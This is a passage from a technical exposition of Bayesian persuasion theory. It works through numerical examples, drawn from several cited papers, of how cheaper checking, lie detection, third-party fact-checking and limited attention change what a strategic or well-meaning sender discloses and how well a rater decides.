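Both parties become worse off as λ falls towards 6. When λ is below 6, there is no belief at which the receiver would give a moderate score without learning more. The sender can no longer get what he wants, and the best he can do is make sure her extreme scores have the right sign, so he reveals everything.

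Cheaper learning could not hurt a flexible learner with two states and two actions. If a rater can only approve or reject, she decides without learning when she is sure enough, and the range of beliefs at which she approves immediately extends to certainty. A sender can therefore always prevent her research by telling her more. By contrast, the range of beliefs at which a rater immediately gives a score of 1 ends well short of certainty, because a rater who is nearly certain prefers to give a 2. The sender induces a belief at the upper end of that range, and cheaper learning lowers that end. Matysková and Montes note that three actions are enough for cheaper learning to hurt the receiver, even if the sender wants the same action in both states.

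The harm also depends on who prefers the more moderate scores. If the sender instead wants scores of 2 and −2 while the rater never goes beyond 1 and −1, he has no reason to withhold information. He reveals everything at every λ, so she does equally well whether learning is easy or hard.

A fall in λ hurts her only when λ is high. At λ = 6, the information cost of certainty is 4.16 for a rater who starts at one half, while she would lose only 4 by giving every answer a 0 without any information. The whole decline occurs in the range where the cost of learning the truth exceeds the loss from the mistakes it would prevent. The sender's evidence still helps her at the worst point in the table, where she loses 2.67, compared with about 3.76 if she had only her own research.

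Matysková and Montes conclude that such a receiver might want to commit to having no other sources. At λ = 10, this would reduce her loss from 2.38 to 2. But if λ later fell to 5, she would miss out on the full disclosure she would get without the commitment. The advice is good only for a receiver who knows λ and expects it to stay the same.

### Tests of fixed accuracy

Even with only two actions, the receiver can be worse off with cheaper checking if she has to take the test as given. In *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) study a certifier who decides partly on what an applicant discloses and partly on her own tests. They show that the applicant may disclose less because she cannot commit in advance to how much she will test, and that she may therefore prefer to commit to a more expensive or less accurate test. In their 2019 working paper, Bizzotto and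 colleagues report that cheaper or more accurate information for approvers can make certification worse and lower total welfare.

Matysková and Montes independently solved an example of the same kind, which is easy to adapt to the rater. She approves or rejects each answer, 30% of the answers are right, and she loses 1 for each wrong decision. For a fee of c, she can run a test that is correct 80% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. If she runs it and follows the result, she loses 0.2 + c on average. She therefore tests when the probability she assigns to the answer being right is between 0.2 + c and 0.8 − c, and otherwise decides immediately.

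At a fee of 0.07, the sender prevents her from testing. He uses posteriors of 0 and 0.73, which get him 41 approvals per 100 answers, 11 of them wrong. Her total loss is 0.11. When the fee falls below about 0.064, he changes his approach, because she will test even an answer that is probably wrong and the test passes one wrong answer in five. He leaves her belief in most answers at the lowest level at which she will test, and raises her belief in the rest to the point where she approves without testing. At a fee of 0.06, his posteriors are 0.26 and 0.74, and her total loss is 0.26, more than twice what it was at 0.07.

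Making the test free does not undo the damage, since her loss is then 0.2, the same as if she ran the test on every answer with no evidence from the sender. The sender gets 43 approvals with a free test and 41 at a fee of 0.064, so cheaper testing helps him as well over this range. Unlike under flexible learning, his payoff can rise here when her costs fall, because she cannot buy a second reading or a more accurate test, and he plans his evidence around the mistakes he knows the test will make.

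### A check that sometimes fails

A similar reversal occurs even with a check that never gives a false reading, such as the one in the running example, which costs c and succeeds with probability q. The envelope method again gives the sender's best policy.

Let x be the rater's belief after the message. Without a check, she makes a mistake with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller. A check removes that mistake with probability q, so it is worth buying when the smaller of the two exceeds c/q. Call this ratio C, and suppose that it is below 1/2, since otherwise she never checks. She rejects immediately when x is below C, approves immediately when x is at least 1 − C, and checks in between. If the check fails, she approves when x is at least 1/2 and rejects otherwise. The probability of approval is therefore

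- 0 for x below C,
- qx from C up to 1/2,
- qx + (1 − q) from 1/2 up to 1 − C,
- 1 from 1 − C upwards.

The sender wants the steepest straight line from the origin to a point on this graph, because for a prior below 1/2 the height of that line at p is the number of approvals he gets. The only candidates are the points where the graph jumps up, at 1/2 and at 1 − C. The line to the first has a slope of 2 − q, and the line to the second has a slope of 1/(1 − C). He gets p times the larger slope, and subtracting the p approvals that full disclosure would bring leaves

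sender's gain = p × the larger of 1 − q and C/(1 − C).

The first term applies when the sender lets the rater check. He then uses the same policy as for a rater who cannot check, with posteriors of 0 and 1/2, and relies on the share 1 − q of checks that fail. The second term applies when he deters her from checking, and it is the fixed-fee cap with C in place of c. Every right answer is approved under both policies, so his gain equals the rate of wrong approvals.

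He gets less from deterring her checks as C falls, because he has to leave more wrong answers out of the recommended group. What he gets from tolerating her checks does not depend on the fee. The two payoffs are equal when C is (1 − q)/(2 − q). For q = 0.8, this happens at a fee of about 0.133. The table shows how the switch from deterring to tolerating affects the rater when p = 0.3.

| Fee c | Posterior when the sender recommends approval | Answers checked | Wrong approvals | Spent on checks | Receiver's total loss |
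|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.14 | 0.825 | 0 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.132 |
| 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.096 |
| 0.006 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.064 |

Cutting the fee from 0.14 to 0.12 lowers wrong approvals from 0.064 to 0.060 but doubles the rater's total loss. At the higher fee, she approves 36 answers out of 100 without looking anything up. At the lower fee, the sender recommends 60, and she checks them all and catches 24 of the 30 wrong ones. Checking adds 0.072 per answer to her loss, while the drop in wrong approvals saves her only 0.004. The fee must fall to about 0.006 before her loss returns to its old level.

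Further cuts in the fee would save the rater time but would not catch any more errors. Lowering the fee alone cannot bring wrong approvals below p(1 − q), which is 0.06 here. Even if checks were free, she would do no better than at a fee just above 0.133, where she never had to run one.

Greater reliability lowers this floor, but it can also make the sender switch from deterring checks to tolerating them. At a fee of 0.15, raising q from 0.38 to 0.42 causes this switch, and the rater's loss rises from 0.196 to 0.264. This corresponds to Bizzotto and colleagues' finding that a certifier may prefer the less accurate technology. When checks are already fairly reliable, the effect reverses. At a fee of 0.12, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 makes it worthwhile for the sender to deter checks again, and the rater's loss falls from 0.132 to 0.046.

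The first good reply to this argument is that the rater may be able to repeat a failed check until it succeeds, at an average cost of C. The sender then goes back to deterring her from checking, as in Yang's market, and at a fee of 0.12 her loss is 0.053. How realistic this is depends on why checks fail. Trying again helps if she overlooked the relevant passage, but not if the document is behind a paywall or the question has no published answer.

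She could also commit in advance to checking every recommended answer unless at least 85% of such answers are right, and to rejecting any answer that fails the check. The sender would then lose some of his right answers if he allowed checks, so he would prefer to meet the 85% standard. Her loss would again be 0.053. But she would not want to follow the rule if an answer that failed a check was still 60% likely to be right, because rejecting it would be a mistake more often than not. In the 2019 working paper, Bizzotto and colleagues recommend that approvers commit to simple testing rules when better information would otherwise reduce disclosure.

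At any checking fee below 0.4 in this example, the rater still loses less than the 0.30 she would lose with no check available. When the sender tolerates checks, her loss is at most 0.14, which occurs just after the sender switches. She therefore has reason to distrust a modest cut in the fee, but no reason to want checking abolished.

### When evidence costs the sender money

So far the sender could produce any evidence at no cost. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) returns to the prosecutor example and gives his investigation a cost of k times the expected reduction in entropy. The paper measures this reduction from a fixed belief of one half, so the cost of an investigation doesn't depend on the judge's prior belief. At k = 0 the judge convicts 60% of defendants, as before. At k = 2 the judge convicts 43%, and the posterior probabilities of guilt are 0.15 and 0.5. The lower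 one is above zero because conclusive proof of innocence would cost the prosecutor too much. At k = 10 he doesn't investigate, and the judge acquits everyone.

The judge's payoff is the same in all three cases because she never strictly prefers to convict. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that a higher k can never make the sender's unique best policy more informative in the Blackwell sense. But a higher k can change what his evidence is about. In an example with a two-part state, the sender reveals only the less important part when evidence is free, but reveals some of the important part when evidence costs a little, which makes the receiver better off.

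When the posteriors are 0.15 and 0.5, about one in seven of the answers that the sender does not recommend is right, so a receiver who can check may look into them. A sender whose evidence is expensive may therefore rely partly on the receiver's own checks to persuade her.

In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) originally argued that, as a general rule for large audiences, cheaper fact-checking leads the sender to choose a strictly less informative message because extreme claims attract more scrutiny. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) repeated the claim in a February draft. The drafts required the sender's verifiable claims to be truthful but placed no condition on his cost of evidence. The strict result does not follow even from their benchmark payoffs. Under those payoffs, the sender's expected loss is smallest when the audience knows the state, so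 without further constraints he would disclose everything, whatever the cost of checking.

Lukyanov and Safaryan have since replaced the general rule with a condition. In the revised model, each receiver again has a private cost of making a perfectly reliable check. These costs are spread uniformly between 0 and an upper limit of at least 1/2, and lowering the limit makes checking cheaper. Receivers approve if their posterior is at least 1/2. The sender gets 1 for an approval and loses κ times the variance of the posteriors that his evidence produces. Cheaper checking may not change his policy, but if it does, he discloses more when κ is below 2 and less when κ is above 2.

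The number 2 comes from the sender's payoff when the receiver's belief x is below 1/2. At such a belief she finds a check worth x, so she checks with probability rx. With probability x she then discovers that the answer is right and approves it, which gives the sender rx² approvals on average. Bringing her to that belief costs him κx², apart from a constant, so his net payoff is (r − κ)x². Since r is at most 2, this payoff is concave for every r when κ is above 2, and he then does better when her possible beliefs are close together. He still has a reason to separate the answers, because approvals jump by 1 − r/2 when the belief reaches 1/2, but this jump shrinks as checks get cheaper and vanishes at r = 2.

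The next table, calculated from Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas, shows what happens as r rises from 1.2 to 2 when 20% of the answers are right and κ is 2.5. This rise in r reduces the highest checking cost from 0.83 to 0.50.

| Highest checking cost | Posteriors after the message | Answers checked | Wrong approvals | Wrong rejections | Receiver's total loss | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
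| 0.83 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.130 |
| 0.67 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 0.59 | 0.07 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.132 | 0.082 |
| 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.162 | 0.076 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.160 | 0.080 |

As the maximum checking cost falls, the sender at first keeps his policy, and the receivers benefit from the lower costs. He then provides less evidence, until he provides none at a maximum cost of 0.53. From the first row to the last, the share of answers checked rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but the receivers' loss also rises, from 0.14 to 0.16. Their total checking costs fall from 0.06 to 0.04 per answer, but their loss from worse decisions rises by twice as much.

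More checking leaves the receivers knowing less because the sender's evidence used to settle most of the answers. In the first row, his evidence shows that 60 answers out of 100 are certainly wrong, and checks settle another 24. In the last row, only the 40 checks settle anything. The receivers' mistakes also change from approving 8 wrong answers out of 100 to approving none but rejecting 12 right ones.

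The sender is also worse off, although he chose to withdraw. He originally spent 0.15 per answer on evidence and obtained 28 approvals per 100 answers, for a payoff of 0.13 per answer. At the end he spends nothing and obtains only 8 approvals, all for right answers that the receivers identify on their own, so his payoff is 0.08. Keeping his old policy at the lowest checking cost would have reduced it further, to 0.05. The receivers would have preferred that policy, because their loss would then have been 0.10.

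Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this happens throughout a region of the model, including when receivers differ slightly in how sure they need to be before approving. For a prior p, the region covers values of κ between 2 and 4(1 − p), with r starting between 4p and 4 − κ and rising to 2. At the usual prior of 0.3 and a κ of 2.5, r must start between 1.2 and 1.5, compared with 0.8 to 1.5 in the example. The receivers' loss could increase by at most 0.023 there, so the effect is weaker when more answers are right.

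The condition on κ is the main reason to doubt that this result applies to the rater. With a prior of 0.2 and κ = 2.5, full disclosure would cost the sender 0.4 per answer and bring him only 0.2 approvals. A cost that high may be realistic for a company deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial. It is much less plausible for a sender who picks quotations from documents he already has and could show a damaging paragraph as easily as a flattering one. If κ is zero, cheaper checks restrain the sender in this model, as they do in the earlier calculations with private costs.

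The damage in this model is limited because the checks are perfect. A receiver who can learn the truth at cost c never loses more than c on an answer, whatever the sender does, since she can always check and then decide correctly. In the example, the average checking cost falls from 0.42 to 0.25. If it fell below 0.14, the receivers would have to be better off than at the start. This isn't guaranteed when checks are unreliable, because a failed check leaves the receiver with whatever evidence the sender chose to provide.

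The dividing line at κ = 2 also depends on how much the receivers' standards differ. If the posteriors they require are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who approve equals the posterior, whatever the cost of checking. Checking leads some receivers who would have approved to find that the answer is wrong, and others who would have rejected it to find that it is right, and these effects cancel exactly. A sender with any positive cost therefore discloses nothing, whatever the cost of checking. Since he has no evidence to withdraw, lowering that cost can only help the receivers.

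Between these extremes, Lukyanov and Safaryan solve a family of cases in which the standards cluster around 1/2, some more tightly than others. The result depends on the ratio of the sender's cost to the tightness of the clustering. When this ratio is below about 0.22, cheaper checking makes him disclose more, and between 0.22 and 2.28 it makes him disclose less, if he discloses anything. Above 2.28 it can make him disclose more again, but only if fewer than about 18% of the answers are right. Predicting the sender's response therefore requires knowing something about the audience's standards as well as his costs. Lukyanov and Safaryan also find that when receivers share what they discover, each of them checks less, the sender may disclose more, and the receivers can be better off even if they know less overall.

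## The case that senders offset better detection

A sender who faces better checking can also keep making claims and lie more often. Min and Ederer show that these extra lies can completely cancel the benefit of a detector. In their model, the sender claims that an answer is either right or wrong. He knows d, the probability that the detector flags a lie, when he commits to his policy.

### How extra lies cancel the detector

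Suppose the sender calls every right answer right, and also calls a share L of the wrong answers right. With a prior of 0.3, right answers make up 0.3 of all cases. Wrong answers whose lies escape the detector make up 0.7 × L × (1 − d). The rater approves unflagged answers as long as the second number is no greater than the first, so the sender lies up to the limit

L = 0.43/(1 − d),

where 0.43 is the three in seven from the case without a detector. He lies about 43% of the wrong answers when d is 0, 57% when it is 0.25 and 86% when it is 0.5. Each time, the rater approves 60 answers out of 100, and half of those are wrong.

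As detection improves, the sender tells more lies, but the number that get through stays the same. Per 100 answers, he tells 30 lies without a detector, 40 when d is 0.25 and 60 when d is 0.5. The detector catches 0, 10 and 30 of them, so 30 get through in each case. Without a detector, he admits that 40 answers are wrong. When d is 0.5, he admits this about only 10, and the detector exposes another 30, replacing the admissions he no longer makes. Marginal Revolution's *Fact Checking Increases Fake News* (2022) popularised the result, though its title is true only of the lies the sender tells, since the number the rater believes does not increase.

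Once d reaches about 0.57, the sender is lying about every wrong answer and cannot lie more often. For a rater who approves at a posterior of 1/2, this threshold is 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right, so it rises as p falls. If only 10% are right, the sender can offset any detector that misses at least one lie in nine. Min and Ederer point out that a receiver who had to pay for better detection would want it only if it raised d above the threshold.

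Above the threshold, a sender who lies about every wrong answer gets 47.5 answers out of 100 approved when d is 0.75. Min and Ederer find that a fully committed sender can get 50 by also calling 44% of the right answers wrong. If the detector flags a claim that an answer is wrong, the rater learns that the answer is right and approves it. If the detector doesn't flag the claim, she thinks the answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and approves it. The sender can therefore tell the truth about a few wrong answers and still get them approved, because the detector never flags a true claim. According to Min and Ederer's formulas, this works only if the sender's commitment binds at least 95% of the time, so 47.5 is probably the better estimate for most real senders.

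The table, calculated from Min and Ederer's formulas, assumes full commitment. The last column replaces the lie detector with a check that reveals the state with probability d, whatever the sender claims.

| d | Wrong answers called right | Right answers called wrong | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Wrong approvals if the check reveals the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
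| 0.25 | 57% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 86% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 95% | 44% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 97% | 77% | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

### Why revealing the truth works better

When a lie detector does not flag a claim, the rater trusts the claim more, which lets the sender lie more. A check that reveals the state does not give him this opportunity, so he keeps the policy he would use without checks, as in Yang's market with automatic checks. Every successful check then benefits the rater. At d = 0.5, checks that reveal the state halve her wrong approvals, while the lie detector leaves them unchanged.

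Min and Ederer show that a detector that only confirms true claims yields the same payoffs as one that only flags lies, although the sender's policy is reversed. But if a rater has both detectors and they always succeed or fail together, they amount to a check that reveals the state, and the sender can no longer offset better detection. A tool that reports "true", "false" or "could not check" may therefore help a rater much more than one that only flags lies, even if both catch the same share of lies.

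Occasional false alarms hurt the sender without helping the rater. Suppose the detector flags half the lies and 5% of the true claims. The sender's approvals fall from 60 to 57, but the rater's loss stays at 0.30 because she approves fewer wrong answers but now rejects a few right ones.

### When the rater pays for each lie check

Min and Ederer leave open what happens if the receiver chooses whether to use the detector. We can work this out for the running example if we assume the sender never calls a right answer wrong. Suppose the rater can pay a fee for a check that catches half of all lies. At a fee of 0.20, the sender prefers to deter her from checking. He recommends 50 answers out of 100, of which 60% are right, and she approves them all unchecked, including the 20 wrong ones. Her total loss is 0.20.

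At a fee of 0.10, he instead recommends 75 answers, of which 30 are right. She would reject these if she could not check, but a check is just worth the fee, so she checks all 75, catches half of the 45 wrong answers and approves the rest. She loses 0.225 from wrong approvals and spends 0.075 on checks. The total of 0.30 equals her loss without a detector.

The sender switches policies at a fee of about 0.19. Below that, he always recommends enough wrong answers to leave the receiver indifferent between checking and rejecting. Her total loss then stays at 0.30 even if the fee falls to zero, because additional wrong approvals offset what she saves on checks. In this case, lowering the fee helps her at first, but she loses the entire gain once the sender switches.

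### Misleading without lying

The sender can avoid the detector if he can make vague statements. Suppose he may also say "this answer is either right or wrong", which is always true. He says this about every right answer and about three in seven of the wrong ones, and admits that the others are wrong. The rater learns how often answers described this way are right, and approves 60 answers. The detector has nothing to flag, however good it is. Genuine but selective quotations could work the same way, provided the rater knows how the sender selects them.

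Min and Ederer also prove that with three or more states, lie detection of any strength leaves both payoffs unchanged, even without vague statements. In one of their constructions, the sender calls good answers wrong and bad ones right, so every claim is false. A flag then adds no information, but a rater who knows the code can still act on the claims. Real senders seem unlikely to do this, and vague statements are a more practical concern, but the construction shows how much the detector depends on words keeping their ordinary meaning.

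### A sender who cannot commit

The strongest objection to the offset is that it requires a sender who previously lied less than he could. At a d of 0.5, he admits to one in seven of his wrong answers, although each extra lie would have an even chance of success. He holds back because he has committed to a policy, and the rater would stop believing unflagged claims if he lied about every wrong answer. Without commitment, he would be tempted to tell those extra lies after seeing the answers.

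Min and Ederer let the commitment bind only some of the time. When it doesn't bind, the sender says whatever helps him most. To be believed, he must admit to enough wrong answers when it does, which sets a minimum on how often it must bind. Better detection lowers that minimum and can replace the commitment entirely. In the running example, the minimum is 57% of the time without a detector, 43% at a d of 0.25, and 14% at a d of 0.5. At the threshold of 0.57, he needs no commitment, because the rater believes unflagged claims even if he calls every answer right.

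This can make better detection harmful. If the commitment binds a third of the time, the rater's loss falls from 0.30 to 0.19 as d rises to 0.36, then jumps back to 0.30. Before the jump, she rejects every unflagged answer, and the sender calls right answers wrong, hoping that a flag will prove them right. After the jump, he can persuade her in the usual way. The initial fall in her loss depends on a sender who wants the detector to catch him, which is hard to imagine in practice. Without such a sender, her loss stays at 0.30 throughout, but wrong approvals still jump from 0 to 0.30 when she starts to believe him.

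*Costly verification and commitment in persuasion* (Zhou, 2023) also considers a sender whose announced plan does not fully bind him, and tests the theory in the laboratory. Easier verification greatly improves the transmission of information when commitment is low, but has a limited effect when commitment is high. This is consistent with the view that senders need commitment to offset better detection, but it doesn't prove that they do offset it. If a check shows whether the sender kept to his plan, for example, it will have little effect on a sender who nearly always does, because it will rarely find a departure from the plan.

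*Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer 2017) models a receiver who can pay to verify how the sender designed the experiment behind his evidence. Communication breaks down when the sender must reveal every outcome but can design the experiment however he likes. If the receiver expected an honest design, she would not pay to inspect it, and the sender could then rig it.

It is unclear whether real senders have enough commitment. A sender who publishes a rule for choosing quotations may still search other documents in private. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) show that a sender who could benefit from such searches cannot obtain his full commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many he can run. But *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes settings where the usual persuasion outcome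 still occurs when the sender chooses what to disclose, because the receiver allows for his selection.

### When the sender is already lying as much as he can

In Shaver's model, the sender cannot commit to a strategy in advance and does not know the receiver's cost of checking. If the receiver checks, she learns whether the sender's claim is true, but if it is false, she does not learn the actual state. Suppose the receiver is a rater who scores answers from 0 to 1, and that wrong, half-right and right answers are equally common and deserve 0, 0.5 and 1. Her loss is the squared distance between the score she gives and the score the answer deserves, and the sender wants the highest possible score.

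The sender tells the truth about an answer when the score it deserves is higher than the average score he could get for it by lying, and he lies when it is lower. Here he tells the truth about right and half-right answers and lies about every wrong one, calling some right and others half right.

Checking helps the rater in two ways. She learns more about the answers she checks (the informational effect), and she discourages the sender from calling half-right answers right (the deterrence effect). If she caught him in this lie, she would assume the answer was wrong, since he usually lies about wrong answers, and would score it 0. The deterrence effect does not occur in every equilibrium, but Shaver proves that in any equilibrium where communication has an influence, the receiver does better than if she could not check.

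The sender doesn't offset better detection here, because he already lies about every wrong answer. Suppose the checking cost is equally likely to take any value up to a maximum of 1. According to Shaver's formulas, the sender calls 82% of the wrong answers right and the other 18% half right. If the maximum falls to 0.5, he calls only 62% of them right, because the rater more often checks answers he calls right. The rater's total loss falls from 0.144 to 0.119, compared with 0.167 if she could not check.

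Lowering the cost of checking can also reduce the number of lies. If the middle group of answers deserves a score of only 1/3, high checking costs allow an equilibrium in which the sender calls those answers right too. This equilibrium disappears once the maximum cost falls below about 0.39. Some lying remains however low the cost becomes, because a rater who expected only the truth would never check, and the sender could then lie freely.

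The rater's gain also depends on the sender not knowing her cost of checking. Shaver notes that in *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection*, where this cost is public, it completely cancels the informational benefit of her checks, so only deterrence leaves her better off. Detection can do more when the two parties' interests partly coincide. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, finds that even infrequent lie detection can then allow the sender to reveal everything.

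### When a third party does the checking

In *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking* (Levkun 2022), a fact-checker decides how often to check each claim, commits to this in advance, and pays for each check. A check shows whether the claim is true, but sometimes fails. The sender cannot commit, and he may stay silent, which leaves nothing to check.

With a prior of 0.3, better checking helps both the sender and the rater, because she approves only answers that a check has confirmed. The sender claims that at least three in seven wrong answers are right. With commitment and no detector, that was the highest rate of lying at which he could still persuade her. In Levkun's model it is the lowest rate he can sustain, because if he lied less, she would believe unchecked claims and he would then want to lie about every wrong answer. Lying more gains him nothing, but more checks get more right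 answers approved. If the fact-checker checks every claim and 80% of the checks succeed, approvals rise from 0 to 24 out of 100 answers, all of them right.

The fact-checker's best policy is to check everything if the fee is below a threshold and nothing if it is above. If he wants to minimise the rater's mistakes, the threshold in this example is 0.40. When the fee falls below that, the rater's loss drops from 0.30 to 0.06, not counting the fees, which the fact-checker pays. This assumes the sender lies as rarely as equilibrium allows. If the sender lies about every wrong answer, the fact-checker spends more of the fees exposing answers the rater would have rejected anyway, and the threshold falls to 0.24.

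A fact-checker who wants the sender to succeed will also check claims, and will pay higher fees than one who sides with the rater if the sender values an approval more than the rater minds a mistake. One who wants the sender to fail never checks, because the rater rejects unconfirmed answers. Adding a second fact-checker can reduce the share of claims that are confirmed or refuted, since each may hope that the other will pay. At a fee of 0.30, a single fact-checker would settle 80% of claims, but in one equilibrium two would settle only 44%.

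A form of offset is possible even without commitment when the rater approves by default. If 60 of 100 answers are right, the sender can stay silent about all 100. The fact-checker then has nothing to check, and the rater approves every answer, including the 40 wrong ones. In another equilibrium, the sender makes claims and the checks reduce wrong approvals to 8. Levkun's model permits both equilibria, so the benefit of checking depends on whether the rater can require the sender to make specific claims.

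Even perfect checks of specific claims may not restrain a sender if there are many states. Yang's online platform, for example, could truthfully say "the quality is at least 0.2" about the same 80% of products that it recommends when customers cannot check. Customers would buy them all because they could rely on the claim, even if the platform could not commit. Titova (2022) proves in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that verifiable claims give the sender his full commitment payoff when the receiver has two actions, the sender wants the same one in every state, and there are enough states. Levkun adds that a fact-checker on the sender's side could provide the verification.

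### Penalties and uncertainty about the detector

In Min and Ederer's model, a sender caught lying loses only that approval. Suppose instead that each flagged lie harms him as much as 1.5 approvals would benefit him, perhaps by damaging his reputation. Lying then benefits him only if 1 − d is greater than 1.5d, so d must be below 0.4. Up to that point he offsets the detector as before, and above it he stops lying, so wrong approvals fall from 30 per 100 answers to none. Levkun cites a field experiment in which politicians were less likely to receive a negative fact-checking rating when the threat of fact-checking was salient, which suggests that such penalties matter in practice.

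The sender must also know how good the detector is. If he expects it to catch half of his lies, he lies about 86% of the wrong answers. If it actually catches only a quarter and the rater knows this, an unflagged answer has a 40% chance of being right, and she rejects everything. The opposite error is less serious. If he expects it to catch a quarter and it catches half, he still gets 50 approvals, 20 of them for wrong answers.

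Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, suggest studying a sender who is cautious about an unknown probability of detection. In their model, the sender judges each policy by the worst outcome that additional information could cause. A sender who knew only that d was between 0.25 and 0.5 would then lie about 57% of the wrong answers, as though d were 0.25. He would offset only the detection he was sure of, and the rater would benefit from any detection above that. Neither this uncertainty nor the penalty would affect a sender who can rely on vague but true statements, because he has no lies for the detector to catch.

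## Limited attention when the sender means well

The senders so far withheld evidence because they wanted approvals. A sender who only wants the rater to judge correctly can also have a reason to withhold some, because if reading takes effort, the rater will skip part of what he shows her, possibly the part she most needs. The economist Herbert Simon called in 1971 for "intelligent information-filtering systems" to deal with this problem. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, worked out when a well-meaning sender should filter and when he should show everything.

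### A sender who ignores effort

In this model, the sender and the receiver agree on which decisions are good. They differ only in that the receiver minds the effort and the sender does not. For example, a teacher may care about a student's exam results but not about the hours of study, and a doctor may care only that the patient makes the right medical decision.

Once the sender has committed to a disclosure policy, the receiver can learn everything on offer or any less informative version of it.

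Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2019), in *Online Appendix for "Attention Management"*, describe disclosure as offering a menu. Each item is something the receiver could learn, and she picks the one that is best for her after accounting for the effort. Full disclosure puts every item on the menu. The sender always wants her to learn more than she would choose to, so he never gains directly from removing an item. He can gain only if removing the item she would have picked leads her to pick another that improves her decisions.

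### Why one issue is a special case

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full disclosure is universally optimal, meaning optimal for every decision the receiver might face and every attention cost the model allows, if and only if there is a single issue. An issue is an independent direction in which her belief can move. With n states, the probabilities must sum to one, so only n − 1 of them can change independently, and there is one issue exactly when there are two states. Whether an answer is right or wrong is one issue, however long the evidence is. If the rater must also judge whether the answer is safe, there are four states and three issues, because she can also learn how correctness and safety are correlated.

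One half of the theorem is that withholding evidence never helps when there are two states. Suppose a rater with access to all the evidence would stop learning once her belief that the answer is right fell to a low value l or rose to a high value h. The sender would like her to continue past h, but at that point more evidence could either raise her belief or lower it. Under full disclosure, she stops at h even though learning more could bring her belief down to l, where she could reject the answer with some confidence. If the sender withholds evidence so that her belief can't fall as low as l, learning more is less valuable to her, so she still stops at h. Whatever he withholds, her belief stays between l and h, so she learns no more than she would under full disclosure.

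We can check this with the entropy cost at λ = 0.5, where a rater who approves or rejects stops checking when her belief reaches 0.12 or 0.88. If the sender withholds enough unfavourable evidence to keep her belief from falling below 0.3, her upper threshold drops from 0.88 to about 0.86, so she is slightly less thorough before approving.

The other half of the result is that with more than one issue, there is always some decision for which withholding information helps. The next example proves this for three states. It extends to more than three if we sort the states into three groups and let the decision and the cost depend only on the group.

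The theorem does not cover the effort of deciphering a message, which Bloedel and Segal study for well-meaning senders as well as self-interested ones.

### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose that wrong, half-right and right answers are equally common and deserve scores of −1, 0 and 1. The rater can give any score in between, and she loses the squared distance between her score and the deserved one. Her best score is therefore the average of the deserved scores, weighted by her beliefs. Her effort lowers her payoff by κ times the expected sum of the squared changes in the probabilities she assigns to the three kinds of answer. Here κ applies to her attention, not to the sender's cost of evidence. Lipnowski and colleagues solve this three-state model in *Optimal Attention Management*, and the figures below come from their formulas.

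Let κ be 0.6. If the sender discloses everything and the rater reads it all, she makes no mistakes but loses 0.40 per answer to effort. She can reduce her effort by finding out only which extreme, right or wrong, she can rule out. Half of the time she learns that the answer is not wrong. She then thinks it is right with probability 2/3 and half right with probability 1/3, so she scores it 2/3. The rest of the time she learns that it is not right and scores it −2/3. Her average squared error is 0.222 and she loses 0.133 to effort, for a total loss of 0.356. She prefers this to reading everything, but the sender considers only her errors and so prefers that she read it all.

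He can do better by leaving out the decisive evidence for about 7% of the right answers and 7% of the wrong ones, so that they look the same as half-right answers. The rater knows he does this. When the evidence suggests that an answer is half right, she assigns a 0.88 probability that the answer is half right, 0.06 that it is right and 0.06 that it is wrong, so she gives it a score of 0. She is now willing to read everything he offers. Her only mistakes are the 4.5 answers in 100 that deserved a 1 or a −1 and got a 0. The average squared error falls from 0.222 to 0.045.

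Withholding the evidence mainly makes the shortcut worse. A rater who takes it no longer separates the half-right answers from the extremes, and some of the answers she groups with the right ones are now wrong, so the shortcut's total cost to her, errors included, rises from 0.356 to 0.396. The total cost of careful reading falls only slightly, from 0.400 to 0.396. She is then indifferent between the two, and by the usual convention she does what the sender prefers. With even slightly more withholding, she would strictly prefer to read carefully.

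The same trade-off may arise in real courts. Lipnowski and colleagues cite work by Lester, Persico and Visschers in which a judge decides what evidence a jury may consider, and the jurors then choose which of it to examine, since examining evidence takes effort. In some of the examples in that work, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

### From downplaying to exaggerating

The quadratic model has a simple test for whether the receiver will pay full attention to a policy. The test compares neighbouring messages when all messages are ordered by the scores they lead to. For each neighbouring pair, the squared difference between the two scores must be at least κ times the squared distance between the two beliefs. The score difference reflects how much it matters to tell the messages apart, and the κ term reflects how much effort that takes. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a policy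 with no redundant messages passes if every neighbouring pair passes.

Under full disclosure, the scores for right and half-right answers differ by 1, and the squared distance between the two certain beliefs is 2. The rater will tell these answers apart only if 1 is at least 2κ, which means κ is at most 0.5. Telling right from wrong takes the same effort, but those scores differ by 2, so she will do it as long as κ is at most 2. She therefore takes the shortcut at any κ between 0.5 and 2.

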